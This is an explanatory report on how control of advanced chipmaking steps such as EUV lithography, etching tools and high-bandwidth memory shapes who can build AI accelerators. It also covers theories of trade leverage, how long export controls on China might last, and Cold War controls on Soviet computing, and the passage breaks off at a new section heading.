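# How long control of advanced chipmaking can decide who builds AI hardware

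## How an AI chip is made and who supplies the scarce steps

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and they buy their machines, memory and materials from a short list of suppliers, most of them in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Since 2019 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments have used this dependence to keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China. How long they can keep doing so is uncertain and depends largely on what each production step requires and who else could supply it.

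*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the supply chain for advanced chips has more than 1,000 steps. Governments that want leverage look for chokepoints, which are steps with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny others the product.

### Design and fabrication

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI accelerators but own no factories. They lay out the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software and license ready-made blocks of circuitry, called core IP. According to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which used data from about 2021, American firms held 96 percent of the EDA market and 52 percent of the core IP market, and the British firm Arm held another 43 percent of core IP. Even so, Lin thought governments might find chip design hard to control over the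 long term, because software and designs cross borders more easily than machines do, and firms in China, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe already design their own logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data).

The finished design goes onto photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. In Lin's figures, Japanese firms supplied 53 percent of the advanced masks, American firms 40 percent and Taiwanese firms 7 percent. Two Japanese companies, JEOL and NuFlare, made 91 percent of the electron-beam writers, the machines that write the masks. These machines can also draw a circuit directly onto silicon without a mask, which suits prototypes and small military batches but is far too slow for mass production.

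The masks then go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly every leading accelerator outside China. It took a record 72.5 percent of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent. These shares cover chips of every generation, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chipmaking. Orders for AI servers filled TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm production lines that quarter, and SMIC has no comparable volume at either.

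### Process nodes and yield

Labels such as 5 nm name process nodes, the successive generations of chip manufacturing. They once referred to the size of a part of the transistor but no longer measure any feature on the chip. By convention, each node's label is about 0.7 times the one before, because shrinking a circuit to 0.7 of its length and width halves its area. Khan's more useful rule of thumb is that a new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as the last. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and 5 nm production in 2020, and now makes chips at 2 nm, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

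Density matters to a buyer mostly because it affects cost. Khan estimated how much more a country would pay for chips if it lost access to those at or below a given node. With a cutoff at 45 nm, the remaining chips were about 25 times as costly as 5 nm chips, then the state of the art. They were five times as costly with a cutoff at 16 nm, and less than twice as costly with a cutoff at 5 nm.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is the other half of cost. A standard first approximation assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, which gives

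yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Take a D of 0.1 per square centimetre, a round number for illustration. A phone chip of 1 square centimetre then works about 90 percent of the time. An accelerator of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one go, works about 45 percent of the time. Now triple the defects. The phone chip still manages 74 percent and the accelerator drops to 9.

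Real accelerators have higher yields than this, because designers include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones. But yield still falls steeply as chips get larger, so a fab can sell good phone chips made on a process that yields very few large AI chips. News that a fab has "reached" a node is therefore weak evidence of how many accelerators it can deliver.

### Printing the pattern

Lithography prints the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The light carries the pattern from the mask to a photoresist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and a formula sets how fine a pattern one exposure can print:

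smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor k1 accounts for everything else, such as the photoresist and the angle of illumination. Engineers have lowered k1 over decades, but it cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines in a single exposure.

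Immersion DUV, the most advanced lithography that Chinese fabs have been able to buy, uses deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A layer of very pure water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, above the limit of 1 in air. With k1 at 0.28, the Rayleigh formula gives a minimum half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. Better optical techniques could lower k1 only to its floor of 0.25, which gives 36 nm.

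EUV machines use extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With k1 at 0.3 and an aperture of 0.33, the formula gives 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nm. The wavelength is 14 times shorter than immersion DUV's, but the printed lines are only a little over three times finer because the mirrors in an EUV machine focus a much narrower cone of light. The machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses because almost every material absorbs EUV.

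Suppose one layer of a chip needs lines at a half-pitch of 20 nm. An EUV machine prints the layer in one exposure. An immersion machine cannot, but it can print every second line, because those are twice as far apart. In a process called multi-patterning, the fab prints and etches half of the lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the other half in the gaps. In a second version, the fab prints one set of lines, deposits a thin film over them, strips the film everywhere except on the side walls, and then removes the original lines. This leaves two narrow lines for every one printed. Repeating the film steps gives four, but usually requires further exposures to cut the lines to length.

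Multiple patterning lets a fab print finer features than a single immersion exposure can, but it takes more time and causes more defects. The second pattern has to align with the first to within a few nanometres, and every extra round of coating, printing and etching could ruin the chip. *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for tighter controls and describes a 7 nm logic chip as going through more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen of the most critical layers each need two to four immersion exposures where EUV would need one. The paper estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as much immersion-scanner time per wafer as TSMC, which also uses EUV. AI Futures Project puts the practical limit of immersion multiple patterning at 7 nm, with 5 nm possible but so far without a viable yield.

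The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines, each of which has more than 100,000 components. It also dominates the market for immersion DUV machines. AI Futures Project, citing 2024 data, puts ASML's share of that market at 98.7 percent, with Nikon of Japan holding the rest. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share at 90 percent, which is close to what Lin reported from 2021 data, so the lower figure may be older. If so, Nikon has been losing market share as an alternative supplier.

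Sources disagree more about the lithography market as a whole. TrendForce (2025) puts ASML's share of lithography equipment at about 94 percent in 2024, while CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Khan's brief, gives the Netherlands 79 percent and Japan 17 percent for the same year. They may define lithography equipment differently; mask writers, for instance, are mostly Japanese. Chinese firms have almost no share in either count, so the difference doesn't affect conclusions about China.

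### The tools around the scanner

Multi-patterning has a side effect that matters for control. It moves work from the lithography machine, or scanner, to the tools that etch patterns and deposit films, and a fab without EUV needs more of those tools for each wafer. American and Japanese firms make most of them. CSET's shares for 2024, by revenue, are these:

| Tool | What it does | Leading suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
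|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | Almost no gain since 2019 |
| Dry etch | Cuts the printed pattern into the wafer | United States 59%, Japan 29% | 11%, up 9 points since 2019 |
| Deposition | Coats the wafer with very thin films | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | 7%, up from 2% in 2019 |
| Polishing | Flattens the wafer between layers | United States 60% | Almost 11% in 2023, up from 1.5% in 2022 |
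| Advanced-packaging fabrication tools | Carry out the same kinds of step when several chips go into one package | United States 65%, Japan 15% | 7%, up 4 points since 2019 |

Chinese toolmakers have gained ground in almost every area except lithography, but CSET warns that market share lags behind innovation and does not show what a company's tools can do. The figures also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds for its own use, which could hide some Chinese progress. Revenue shares can also overstate progress because they combine easy products with hard ones. Chinese firms held 10 percent of the physical vapour deposition market in 2024 but under 1 percent of the market for atomic layer deposition, which lays down films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most at the leading edge. Lin noted that AMEC, a Chinese firm, already sold etching tools for TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm lines, though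 not for the finest features.

A supplier's nationality can also be ambiguous. ETO, the CSET project that maintains the underlying data, assigns each company to the country of its ultimate parent, wherever its factories are. Mattson Technology is based in the United States, but the Chinese investor Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016. Lin listed Mattson among the American firms that supplied 90 percent of rapid thermal processing tools, a kind of furnace that Lin considered a significant chokepoint. CSET, by contrast, counts Mattson's sales of dry stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist, towards China's 35 percent of that market.

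Some of the most concentrated markets are for unglamorous equipment. According to Lin, two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96 percent of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. Inspection and measurement tools, which find the defects and misalignments that lower yield, come from more countries. Khan writes that controls on them might require cooperation from the United States and Japan and, depending on the tool, the Netherlands, Germany, Israel, South Korea and France. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks California's KLA, an inspection specialist, among the five largest equipment makers. ASML ranked first, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market, so about four-fifths of chipmakers' equipment spending went to other companies.

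### Memory and packaging

The logic chip does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. HBM is a vertical stack of several chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A base die at the bottom of the stack connects the memory to the processor.

Three companies supply practically all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026 SK hynix had 50 percent of revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding, so no other supplier has a visible share. A year earlier SK hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15. Suppliers' shares can evidently change fast while control of HBM stays in South Korea and the United States, where all three companies are based. The market for DRAM of all kinds is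 less concentrated, and China's CXMT took 9 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). HBM is made of stacked DRAM, so a Chinese firm already sells its basic ingredient in volume but has no visible share of the HBM market.

The last step is packaging, which joins the logic chip and the HBM stacks into one unit. As an example of advanced packaging, the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* describes chips stacked in one package so that they communicate better. An accelerator typically has its logic and memory side by side on a base with very dense wiring, and TSMC does much of this packaging itself for the chips it makes.

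Packaging is probably the hardest physical step for a government to restrict. By CSET's count, four of the ten largest contract packaging companies by 2024 revenue have their headquarters in China, though that is better evidence about conventional packaging than about the kind accelerators need. The 65 percent American share in the table covers only fabrication tools adapted for packaging, not the bonding machines that join the chips together.

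### What a government can do with a chokepoint

The simplest way to use control over a scarce step is to deny others access to it. AI Futures Project reports that no EUV machine has entered China since the Netherlands blocked the first sale, and without one, Chinese fabs cannot effectively go below 7 nm. Such a block lasts until the other side builds a substitute that works in a fab at scale, not just a laboratory prototype.

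A government with the more modest aim of delay accepts that its rival will eventually succeed and tries to make that take longer. A control that fails after eight years may have fully achieved this aim. Khan's brief shows a tradeoff between how much a ban hurts and how long it lasts. A ban on equipment for 45 nm and below would hurt most, but Khan rated it only moderately effective even in the near term, because SMIC already had substantial capacity in that range and Chinese toolmakers were working on it. A ban at 5 nm and below would hold for the long term, since China would have to develop EUV, but it might have little effect on China's capacity because China had no fabs at that level.

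The remaining use is to keep selling, with conditions, which was Khan's actual goal. The United States and its allies would withhold chipmaking tools so that China kept importing advanced chips, then allow those chips for civilian purposes and refuse them for uses such as military AI or mass surveillance. American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies with fabs in China could still receive equipment as long as they obeyed the controls on chips. This leverage lasts only while the customer would rather buy chips than make them, and every refusal is a reason to make them. So a government that freely denies sales at one step may weaken the influence it hoped to keep at another.

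How quickly a cutoff reduces chip output also depends on whether the scarce item is a machine or a supply that runs out. A scanner that has already been imported keeps working, and Khan thought imported equipment might take years to fall into disrepair. Photoresist gets used up like printer ink, so a fab that loses its supply loses output much sooner. The effect of losing servicing falls somewhere between the two. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work on site in China, according to the American Enterprise Institute, which wants governments to stop the servicing.

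Governments have so far concentrated on machines and, more recently, on memory. The main measures since 2019 are:

- 2019: The Dutch government declines to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, and of equipment for Chinese fabs that make logic chips at about 16 nm and below or advanced memory.
- January 2023: The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reach an informal agreement to restrict certain lithography tools.
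- July 2023: Japan starts to require export licences for a wider range of chipmaking equipment.
- September 2023: The Netherlands starts to require licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines. It extends the requirement to further models in September 2024.
- December 2024: The United States adds HBM to its controls, along with more chipmaking tools and the software that helps immersion machines do multi-patterning. It also blacklists further Chinese toolmakers, among them the polishing specialist Hwatsing.

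The Dutch government controls exports of immersion DUV machines, and some Chinese fabs cannot legally receive them. But AI Futures Project reports that China can still legally import ASML's NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips through multi-patterning.

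## Why control of a supply step lasts or wears away: the theory

In Khan's analysis, the equipment ban that would hurt China most was also one of the easier ones for China to get around. Scholars of trade and power have worked on versions of this tradeoff since the 1940s. Their theories explain fairly well which chokepoints should last and why using one tends to weaken it, but they are much less useful for estimating how many years that takes.

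### Trade dependence as power

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, written after Nazi Germany had used trade to gain a hold over its smaller neighbours. He argued that trade strengthens a government in two ways. Imports can supply what it needs in a conflict, which he called the supply effect. Trade also gives it influence over any partner that would find a stoppage hard to bear. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), which traces this kind of power through the world trade network, restates his test of dependence as how well a country could find other suppliers and other customers if the trade stopped.

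By that test, even a firm with 90 percent of sales has little power over customers who could switch within months. Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in governments' efforts to make their own semiconductors and stockpile rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets.

In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his earlier work for dwelling on unequal trade and neglecting the reaction to it. A small country thinks about its dependence all the time, while the large country has other concerns, so the small country may try harder to escape than the large one tries to stop it. This argument fits China less well, because Washington gives China a great deal of attention.

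Hirschman thought mainly about pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at networks in which money, data or goods pass through a few hubs with far more connections than the others. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut an adversary off from it, which they call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

A state that has the hub also needs domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. In their case study of SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could watch transfers and cut others off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent but had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to shut other states out. The same conditions apply to chips. ASML is under Dutch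 jurisdiction, so an American policy on lithography depends on a Dutch decision.

Farrell and Newman expect networks to produce lasting imbalances of power. They argue against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who thought such imbalances would shrink as other countries filled gaps in the network. Applying either view to chipmaking takes some care. Banks use SWIFT largely because other banks use it, so even a better rival would struggle to attract members. A chipmaker that found a scanner as good as ASML's could buy it without waiting for TSMC to do the same. ASML is protected mostly by the difficulty of making the machine. Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only to note that anecdotal evidence there fits their cases.

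### An economic model of the threat

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn these ideas into a model. A dominant country, the hegemon, controls an input that foreign firms use. Every government first sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms. The hegemon then tells foreign firms to meet its demands or lose the input, and a firm gives in if

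value with access − cost of the demands ≥ value without access

The hegemon's power is the gap between the value of its product to a customer and the value of the customer's alternatives, before the hegemon has demanded anything. It can widen the gap by making its own product better or cheaper, or by making the alternatives worse. Economies of scale do both, because each customer who joins the dominant supplier makes it larger and leaves its competitors smaller.

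Power rises steeply as the hegemon's share of supply approaches 100 percent. Clayton and colleagues stress the difference between controlling 85 and 95 percent of an input, since the extra tenth could be enough to give a medium-sized country a workable alternative. The usual formula for production functions of the kind they use shows why. If a buyer loses suppliers who had a share s of its spending, the cost of the input rises by a factor of

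(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

where e is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one supplier's product replaces another's. With e set at 3 for illustration, losing half of supply raises the cost 1.4 times. Losing 85 percent raises it 2.6 times, and losing 95 percent raises it 4.5 times.

American firms supply 59 percent of dry etching tools and Japanese firms 29 percent. If Chinese fabs bought in those proportions, the formula implies that an American ban would multiply their costs by about 1.6, and a joint ban with Japan by about 2.9. The real numbers would differ, because the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand freely at the same price and that their tools are imperfect replacements for every job. For EUV machines it gives an infinite cost, though in practice the buyer falls back on multi-patterning.

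The model's main result is that governments move away from the hegemon when they expect threats. In the simplest version, each country subsidises its home alternative and bans the hegemon's product, which leaves the hegemon with no power. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and in their general model the move away is only a tendency. But they describe how it can reinforce itself in a "fragmentation doom loop", where each country that leaves makes the dominant system less useful to the others and gives them more reason to leave. A hegemon that credibly promises to take only a small part of the gains can do better than one that takes everything, because other countries keep buying from it.

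Clayton and colleagues built the basic model around financial services, with a hegemon that uses threats to extract concessions. Chip controls mostly just deny access. A Chinese fab can't get an EUV machine by making concessions, so the reward for developing one is larger than in the model, and a promise of restraint would do little to discourage that. The model also covers only what they call the medium run, in which a country that loses access can rely only on replacements it has already built. It therefore shows the direction in which a chokepoint's power changes, but not how fast.

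### The reward for replacing a supplier and the ability to do it

In all of these theories, using a chokepoint increases the target's reward for replacing it. Before the controls, Chinese fabs that could choose bought the best tools available, which were rarely Chinese. Fabs that can no longer buy those tools will accept inferior domestic ones and help the toolmakers improve them. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) warned in 2024 that Chinese firms would design American parts out of their products, weakening the controls in the longer term (cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, gives India's space agency as an example of such replacement. After losing access to foreign propulsion technology, the agency built cheap launchers that now compete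 worldwide.

But a larger reward doesn't guarantee success. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu) estimates a model on trade and patent citations and finds that American export controls slow technical progress in both China and the United States. China loses much of the knowledge that arrives with trade, and American firms do less research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that controls deter innovation in the countries they target, though the effect varies by industry and firm size. A Hoover Institution study of controls on the Soviet Union and China concludes that innovation in the target country depends more on how that country organises research than on trade restrictions.

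These findings can all be true. A control may reduce innovation across an economy while concentrating money and engineers on the few items it blocks. Broad measures such as patent counts would then fall even as the chokepoint weakened. A finding that controls have slowed Chinese innovation in general is therefore fairly weak evidence of their effect on lithography.

### What slows replacement

One obstacle even for a government with plenty of money is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not convey. A new entrant can buy or steal a design and still fail to get the machine running, because the engineers who know which adjustment fixes which fault work for somebody else.

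Practice also lowers costs. Under the learning curve, a common rule of thumb in manufacturing, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage every time a firm's total output doubles. If that percentage is 20, a supplier that has made 64 times as many machines as a newcomer has had six more doublings, so its unit cost is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent, of the newcomer's. In an open market the newcomer may never sell enough to close that gap, but a ban on the supplier's sales gives it the customers it lacked. Learning by doing therefore protects a chokepoint less once its owner stops selling.

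Small markets also help the incumbent. If developing a product costs billions and the world buys a few dozen a year, one supplier can recover its costs, but two might both lose money. No private investor would fund the second. A government might, because it values security of supply as well as profit, and a cutoff has its strongest effect on that decision. *To Protect America's Edge, Focus on Tech Indigenization* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that controls work best when they protect key advantages and, where relevant, prolong a country's dependence on foreign technology. It is hard to prolong that dependence while refusing to sell.

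The remaining obstacle is that by the time a rival has copied this year's machine, the leader sells a better one. How much that matters depends on what the control is for.

### Will chip controls outlast China's hold on rare earths?

*The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) makes the fullest argument that chip controls will last. Alvin Camba, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares these controls with China's control of rare earths. He uses five tests to judge whose leverage would have lasted longer if both sides had escalated as far as they could in 2025.

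| Test | China's rare earths | American and allied chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Price spikes make new mines and refineries worth building | Controls keep Chinese firms from learning by working with foreign ones, as they did in telecoms and electric cars |
| Replaceability | Many countries have the ores, and the West developed the refining methods decades ago | American and allied firms make about 90 percent of chipmaking equipment |
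| Precision | A ban also raises prices for China's own magnet makers | Rules can single out chips by performance |
| Feedback | Each use brings more Western subsidies for alternatives | Chip sales pay for the next generation of chips |
| Sustainability | Pollution and rising costs make refining harder to maintain | Large technology firms and deep capital markets support the lead |

The comparison is probably right about where the two chokepoints are weakest. Separating rare earths is known chemistry, while only ASML sells EUV machines. But the history fits Camba's durability test poorly. China's dispute with Japan in 2010 raised rare-earth prices, by some estimates as much as tenfold, and Japan then diversified its suppliers. Fifteen years later, by Camba's figures, China still dominated the refining of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with about 70 percent of world capacity. Camba attributes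 this to cheap and reliable Chinese imports, which removed the incentive to build alternatives. If so, a chokepoint can recover when its owner resumes selling, as Clayton and colleagues' result about restraint would suggest.

Camba also applies the feedback test differently to each side. He counts the Western investment that follows China's rare earth restrictions as a loss of Chinese leverage, but treats China's adaptation to American chip restrictions as a source of revenue for American suppliers. That revenue lasts only as long as China buys, and a full ban would end it. Camba reports that Beijing intended to limit purchases of Nvidia's H200, an older chip that Washington had approved for sale. The effect of controls on suppliers is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues find that controls reduce American research, while a CSIS study of thirty firms found no harm to innovation.

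Camba's exception for heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, is more useful than his general rule. He expects alternatives to them to grow slowly because the separation chemistry is complex, the markets are small and almost all processing is in China. Much the same features protect ASML. This suggests that how long control lasts depends on the particular step rather than on a country's whole position, so some chip chokepoints could fail before some rare-earth ones do.

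He gives no dates or probabilities for his three possible futures. In one the controls endure, in another China settles into mid-tier chips and older tools, and in the third allied cohesion breaks down for a time and China recovers some ground. In his account, the whole outcome depends on allied coordination, which has little to do with technology. By the time he wrote, China's rare-earth threat had already won a one-year pause in an American export rule, so a country can use short-lived leverage to suspend a longer-lasting form of control.

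### A relative lead and a fixed threshold

Camba describes long-lived controls as ones that "renew their force with each innovation cycle". This is true of a relative lead, where the rival stays some number of years behind, but not of a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold is an amount of computing power that is enough for some purpose, such as training a model that could help to build weapons. Once the rival has that amount, the size of the lead no longer matters for that purpose.

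Suppose the leader's computing power doubles every nine months, the rate Camba cites from the research group Epoch AI for leading American AI systems, and the rival follows the same path five years later. Five years of doubling gives the leader about 100 times the rival's computing power, and this ratio never shrinks, so control has held fully on the relative measure. But the rival still reaches each level of computing power five years after the leader. If the leader reached a dangerous level in 2026, the rival would reach it in 2031.

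The delay is shorter if the threshold falls. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given AI capability with less computing power, and much of what they find spreads through papers and published models. Suppose the requirement for some capability also halves every nine months, for both sides. The rival then gains on the threshold from two directions, and the same five-year lag in computing power delays it by only two and a half years. In general, if computing power grows at a rate g and the requirement falls at a rate a, a lag of N years in computing power gives

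delay = N × g / (g + a)

provided that the rival learns of the better methods at once. Keeping algorithms secret would lengthen the delay, and controls on chipmaking tools do nothing about that.

A rival can also cross a threshold without catching up in chipmaking. Total computing power is the number of chips times the performance of each, so a country stuck at 7 nm can still add to its total by making more 7 nm chips and paying for more factories and electricity. Even if a ban on EUV lasted for decades, the rival could cross the threshold in that time, depending on how large the threshold is and how many chips the rival can produce.

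A control can keep a rival below a threshold today without slowing its progress in building tools. Such a control fails all at once when the tools work. A current shortage of advanced chips in China is therefore weak evidence about how long the chokepoint will last.

### How long is long enough?

A government that wants a lead of a few years in some capability needs its controls to last until the capability arrives and then for the length of the lead. If the capability arrives in 2030 and the government wants a two-year lead, the controls have to hold until 2032, when the Dutch block on EUV machines would have lasted 13 years. The controls account only for the part of the rival's lag that would not have existed without them, and the Hoover study gives some reason to think that part is smaller than the whole lag.

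A government needs leverage when it negotiates an international agreement to limit AI. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, a rival accepts limits as long as losing access to foreign chips would hurt it more than the limits would. As the rival's own tools improve, losing access hurts it less, so it will accept fewer limits next year than this year. A government that plans to trade access for an agreement therefore loses leverage by waiting, unless its own chips are improving fast enough to make access more valuable. Whether it still needs that leverage after the signing depends on how the parties enforce the deal. The agreement could outlast the chokepoint if they can inspect each other's data centres, but probably not if the only penalty is a cutoff.

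An agreement could even slow replacement, because a promise of steady supply gives a rival less reason to build an alternative. But the rival has to believe the promise, and a supplier that has refused to sell for years will have more trouble convincing it than one that has never refused. The rival could also accept the chips and keep developing its own tools.

A permanent monopoly requires that the control never fail. A chokepoint with a 3 percent chance of failing each year would have an 86 percent chance of lasting five years and a 22 percent chance of lasting fifty. The real risk is unlikely to stay constant, because a rival's engineering progress accumulates, governments change, and new production methods can make an old machine unnecessary. Chip equipment alone therefore looks like a very weak basis for permanent control.

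### Turning a temporary monopoly into a lasting one

A more serious argument is that the monopoly only has to last until its holder has converted it into another kind of power. Better chips let the leader build highly capable AI first. That AI then does research, industrial work and military planning, which widens the lead. Eventually the leader is strong enough to stop anyone else from building comparable hardware, even a rival that has learned to make lithography machines.

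Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, would make it technically feasible for an institution to keep its goals stable for an extremely long time. Past regimes ended for reasons including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social change that favoured new values. An institution run by AI could copy a detailed record of its goals without error, and use AI systems that do not age to carry out those goals and prevent disruption. *What is lock-in* reports that Riedel has elsewhere defined values as locked in if they belong to a single AI-run decision-making agency at the top of the world order and do not change.

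Their argument is about feasibility, and it assumes an institution that can already defend itself. A lead in chips gives a country far less power than that. China has nuclear weapons, so it can threaten unacceptable damage even with a hundredth of the leader's computing power. No single government holds the monopoly either, and allies who agree to delay China might not agree to make one ally permanently dominant.

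The holder also has to complete the conversion before the rival crosses whatever threshold gives it comparable AI. In the example above, that left two and a half years, even with a five-year lag in computing power. Advocates can reply that two years may be plenty if AI can do AI research quickly enough, but their argument then depends on a forecast about AI progress, and the chokepoint only has to supply the head start.

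Others doubt the idea of lock-in itself. Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history partly because of lock-in, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called it one of the weakest parts of his case. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. The 2022 report filled some of that gap, but even if lasting stability is possible, competing states might not allow it.

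*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, argues that control over the inputs to a general-purpose technology is durable and tends to entrench itself. It draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who described how firms use market power to gain political power, then use political power to gain market power. This is plausible for companies, but export controls can conflict with a dominant company's interests. Nvidia and ASML earn money by selling, and they can use their political influence to loosen those controls.

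The conversion argument also affects how the rival behaves before any conversion happens. A country that expects to be a few years behind may tolerate the controls and work on its own machines. If it comes to believe that those years will leave it behind permanently, it has reason to spend far more on replacements, steal what it cannot build, and perhaps use force while it still can.

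## How long earlier technology controls and leads held

Earlier technology controls and leads lasted from about a year to 45 years, though few cases have good records. These cases supply durations, which the theories do not. For chipmaking, the reasons each lead lasted or ended are probably more useful than the average duration.

### Soviet computers under the Western embargo

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union. It particularly targeted computing equipment, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The members revised their list of banned goods every few years and ended the arrangement in 1994, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet.

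By the 1960s the Soviet Union was struggling to mass-produce advanced technology. In 1967 the Communist Party's Central Committee passed a resolution that the historian Anne Fitzpatrick calls the "Make-or-Take" decision, as Cappiello relates in a University of Maryland thesis. The leadership largely chose to take foreign technology rather than develop its own. It announced a family of mainframe computers, Ryad, the same year. CIA analysts thought it made the final decision to follow IBM's designs in 1969, when five Eastern European countries joined the project. The first machines came out in 1972, according to TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing*, eight years after IBM announced the System/360, which they imitated.

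Soviet engineers copied chips too. *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a declassified CIA assessment, matched nine Soviet microprocessors with the American chips they resembled. The Soviet versions came three to seven years later, about five on average. Across computing, the American lead ranged from three years in memory chips to more than ten in high-performance magnetic disks.

This kind of lag can last indefinitely, like the constant five-year lag in computing power in the earlier example. To close it, Soviet engineers would have had to copy faster each time or develop their own designs instead.

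Copying designs faster was difficult because they had to suit Soviet factories. Many Soviet processors were bit-slice devices, which divide the work of one processor among several simpler chips. A single-chip processor is cheaper, smaller and more reliable, but harder to manufacture. The analysts concluded that Soviet engineers used bit-slice designs so widely because their chip production was weak.

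Low Soviet output made this worse. American manufacturers credited much of their improvement in yield to volume, since making many chips soon reveals which step is ruining them. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

Buying a whole factory didn't necessarily help. A Japanese company built a plant in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, an older technology that the Soviet military valued because it could withstand radiation. The company handed over the plant in December 1976, the year it stopped making such memory itself. The plant was rated to make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under a twentieth of its capacity for that period. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

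The embargo also leaked badly. According to the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the Soviet Union obtained more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. It copied the design of an American memory-chip tester it had obtained, which saved several hundred man-years of work. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* calls Western equipment very important, "if not crucial", to the progress of Soviet chip production.

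American officials disagreed about whether the Western lead was shrinking. The Pentagon said in September 1985 that Soviet investment had narrowed it, particularly in microelectronics. Six months earlier the CIA had expected the lead in computing to grow for the rest of the decade, and Gannes (1985), in *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense*, also saw a danger that the Soviet Union would fall further behind. The CIA's view is probably better evidence for chips, because its analysts compared the delivery dates of equivalent products. The Pentagon paper drew on the Farewell papers, which were internal Soviet documents. A National Academies panel warned that the officials who wrote them may have inflated their successes. The Pentagon was also making a public case for guarding Western technology more closely.

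It is hard to say how much of the gap CoCom caused. The CIA's list of reasons for the lag mostly describes problems in Soviet institutions: rigid planning, secrecy that led separate teams to duplicate work, managers who had no incentive to take risks, and design institutes that had little contact with factories. The list doesn't include the embargo, but the analysts thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time. CoCom therefore probably had some effect by making both harder to get.

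### Lithography changed hands twice without an embargo

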